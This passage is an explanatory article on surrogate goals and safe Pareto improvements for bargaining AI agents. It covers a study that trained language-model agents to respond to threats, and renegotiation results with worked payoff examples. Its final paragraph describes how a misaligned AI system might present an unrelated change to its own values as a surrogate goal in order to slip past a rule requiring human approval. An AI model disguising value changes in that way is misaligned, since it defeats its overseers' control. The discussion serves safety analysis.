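They then tried to give language-model agents a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. The agent could only give in or refuse. One method explained the idea in the prompt, and another trained the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. A third divided the work into separate steps:

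1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that the rival would otherwise have made.
3. In a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

The last step matters because a model may be less likely to give in if it has information showing that no real harm will follow. A fourth method added training to improve the rewriting.

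Training the model's responses and using the three steps worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. An example of a side effect is an agent trying to stop people from burning money when nobody has made a threat. The study shows that developers can get a language model to respond in roughly the right way, but it did not test whether a rival would believe the agent and redirect its threats.

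Surrogate goals also do nothing about the other two routes. A spiteful agent wants real harm, so it would lose by accepting a harmless substitute. An agent that causes suffering as a by-product isn't making a threat, so there is no threat to redirect.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their set-up, each player sends a representative to play a game. The players don't know how the representatives will play, but they can change the representatives' instructions. They look for a change that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the representatives would have done originally.

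In later work the definition covers any change to the way agents bargain. If *p* stands for the programs that two agents would have used and *f*(*p*) for the changed versions, then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*p*)

for each agent *i* and every possible *p*, where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's payoff. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, or even predict how the bargaining will go.

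DiGiovanni illustrates a fallback for failed bargaining with two hypothetical agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both have "renegotiation programs", they make the same demands, but if those demands clash, they fight for control without the device. They could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war, provided that the simulation contains no minds that can suffer. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as an imperfect historical precedent.

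In the game with demands of 60 and 40, agents that each demanded 60 half the time clashed in a quarter of their encounters and averaged 45 units. Suppose they agree to replace the full fight with a limited one in which each side loses 10 units instead of 20. A clash then leaves each with 40 on average instead of 30, and if their demands stay the same, their overall average rises to 47.5.

### Why an opponent might not go along

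An agent might agree to the limited fight and then find that its rival bargains harder. If B joins the agreement and A responds by always demanding 60, B gets 40 units whether it yields or clashes. B would have averaged 45 by staying out, so it will refuse to join if it foresees this. If both agents always demand 60, each gets 40, which is also less than they had without the agreement. This is the problem with fallbacks described earlier, and it can arise even if the fallback never fails.

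B could therefore join only if A's demands don't depend on whether B joins. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence and thinks it may not be enough. An agent that expects its rival to take part might demand 60 per cent and keep that demand even if the rival stays out, though it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the rival would stay out. The higher demand then makes a full-scale conflict more likely. Researchers have not settled whether agents also need to rule out demands that are higher because of such expectations.

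Two agents that both want an improvement may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. After a clash, for example, one might propose a limited fight and the other an equal split. Torges raised the same difficulty about second rounds of bargaining.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, found conditions under which these obstacles disappear. Each agent then prefers to renegotiate and can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, though they also proved that renegotiation doesn't guarantee anything better. In the game with demands of 60 and 40, that payoff is the 40 units an agent gets by yielding. In a dispute where the loser could end up with nothing, the guarantee is only that neither agent does worse than if it had surrendered completely. That would still matter a great deal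 if the alternative was a carried-out threat far worse than surrender.

The conditions are demanding. The agents must choose their programs independently, and each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. They must also not believe that a rival that refuses to take part would bargain harder against agents that do. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites rivals to exploit it. In unpublished work, he has found that the main argument doesn't seem to require independent choices, but he hasn't fully checked this.

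DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will "likely" use safe Pareto improvements by default, since every party gains from them. He does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because early systems or the people in charge of them might rule out these improvements by mistake, for example if an agent makes a crude commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation. Timing may matter too, since surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands before it cares about the surrogate goal has less reason to be cautious.

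A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war cut the system off from every human who could approve, it could not adopt a surrogate goal when one was most needed. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that situation. The developer would have to word this exception carefully, because a misaligned system might describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal.
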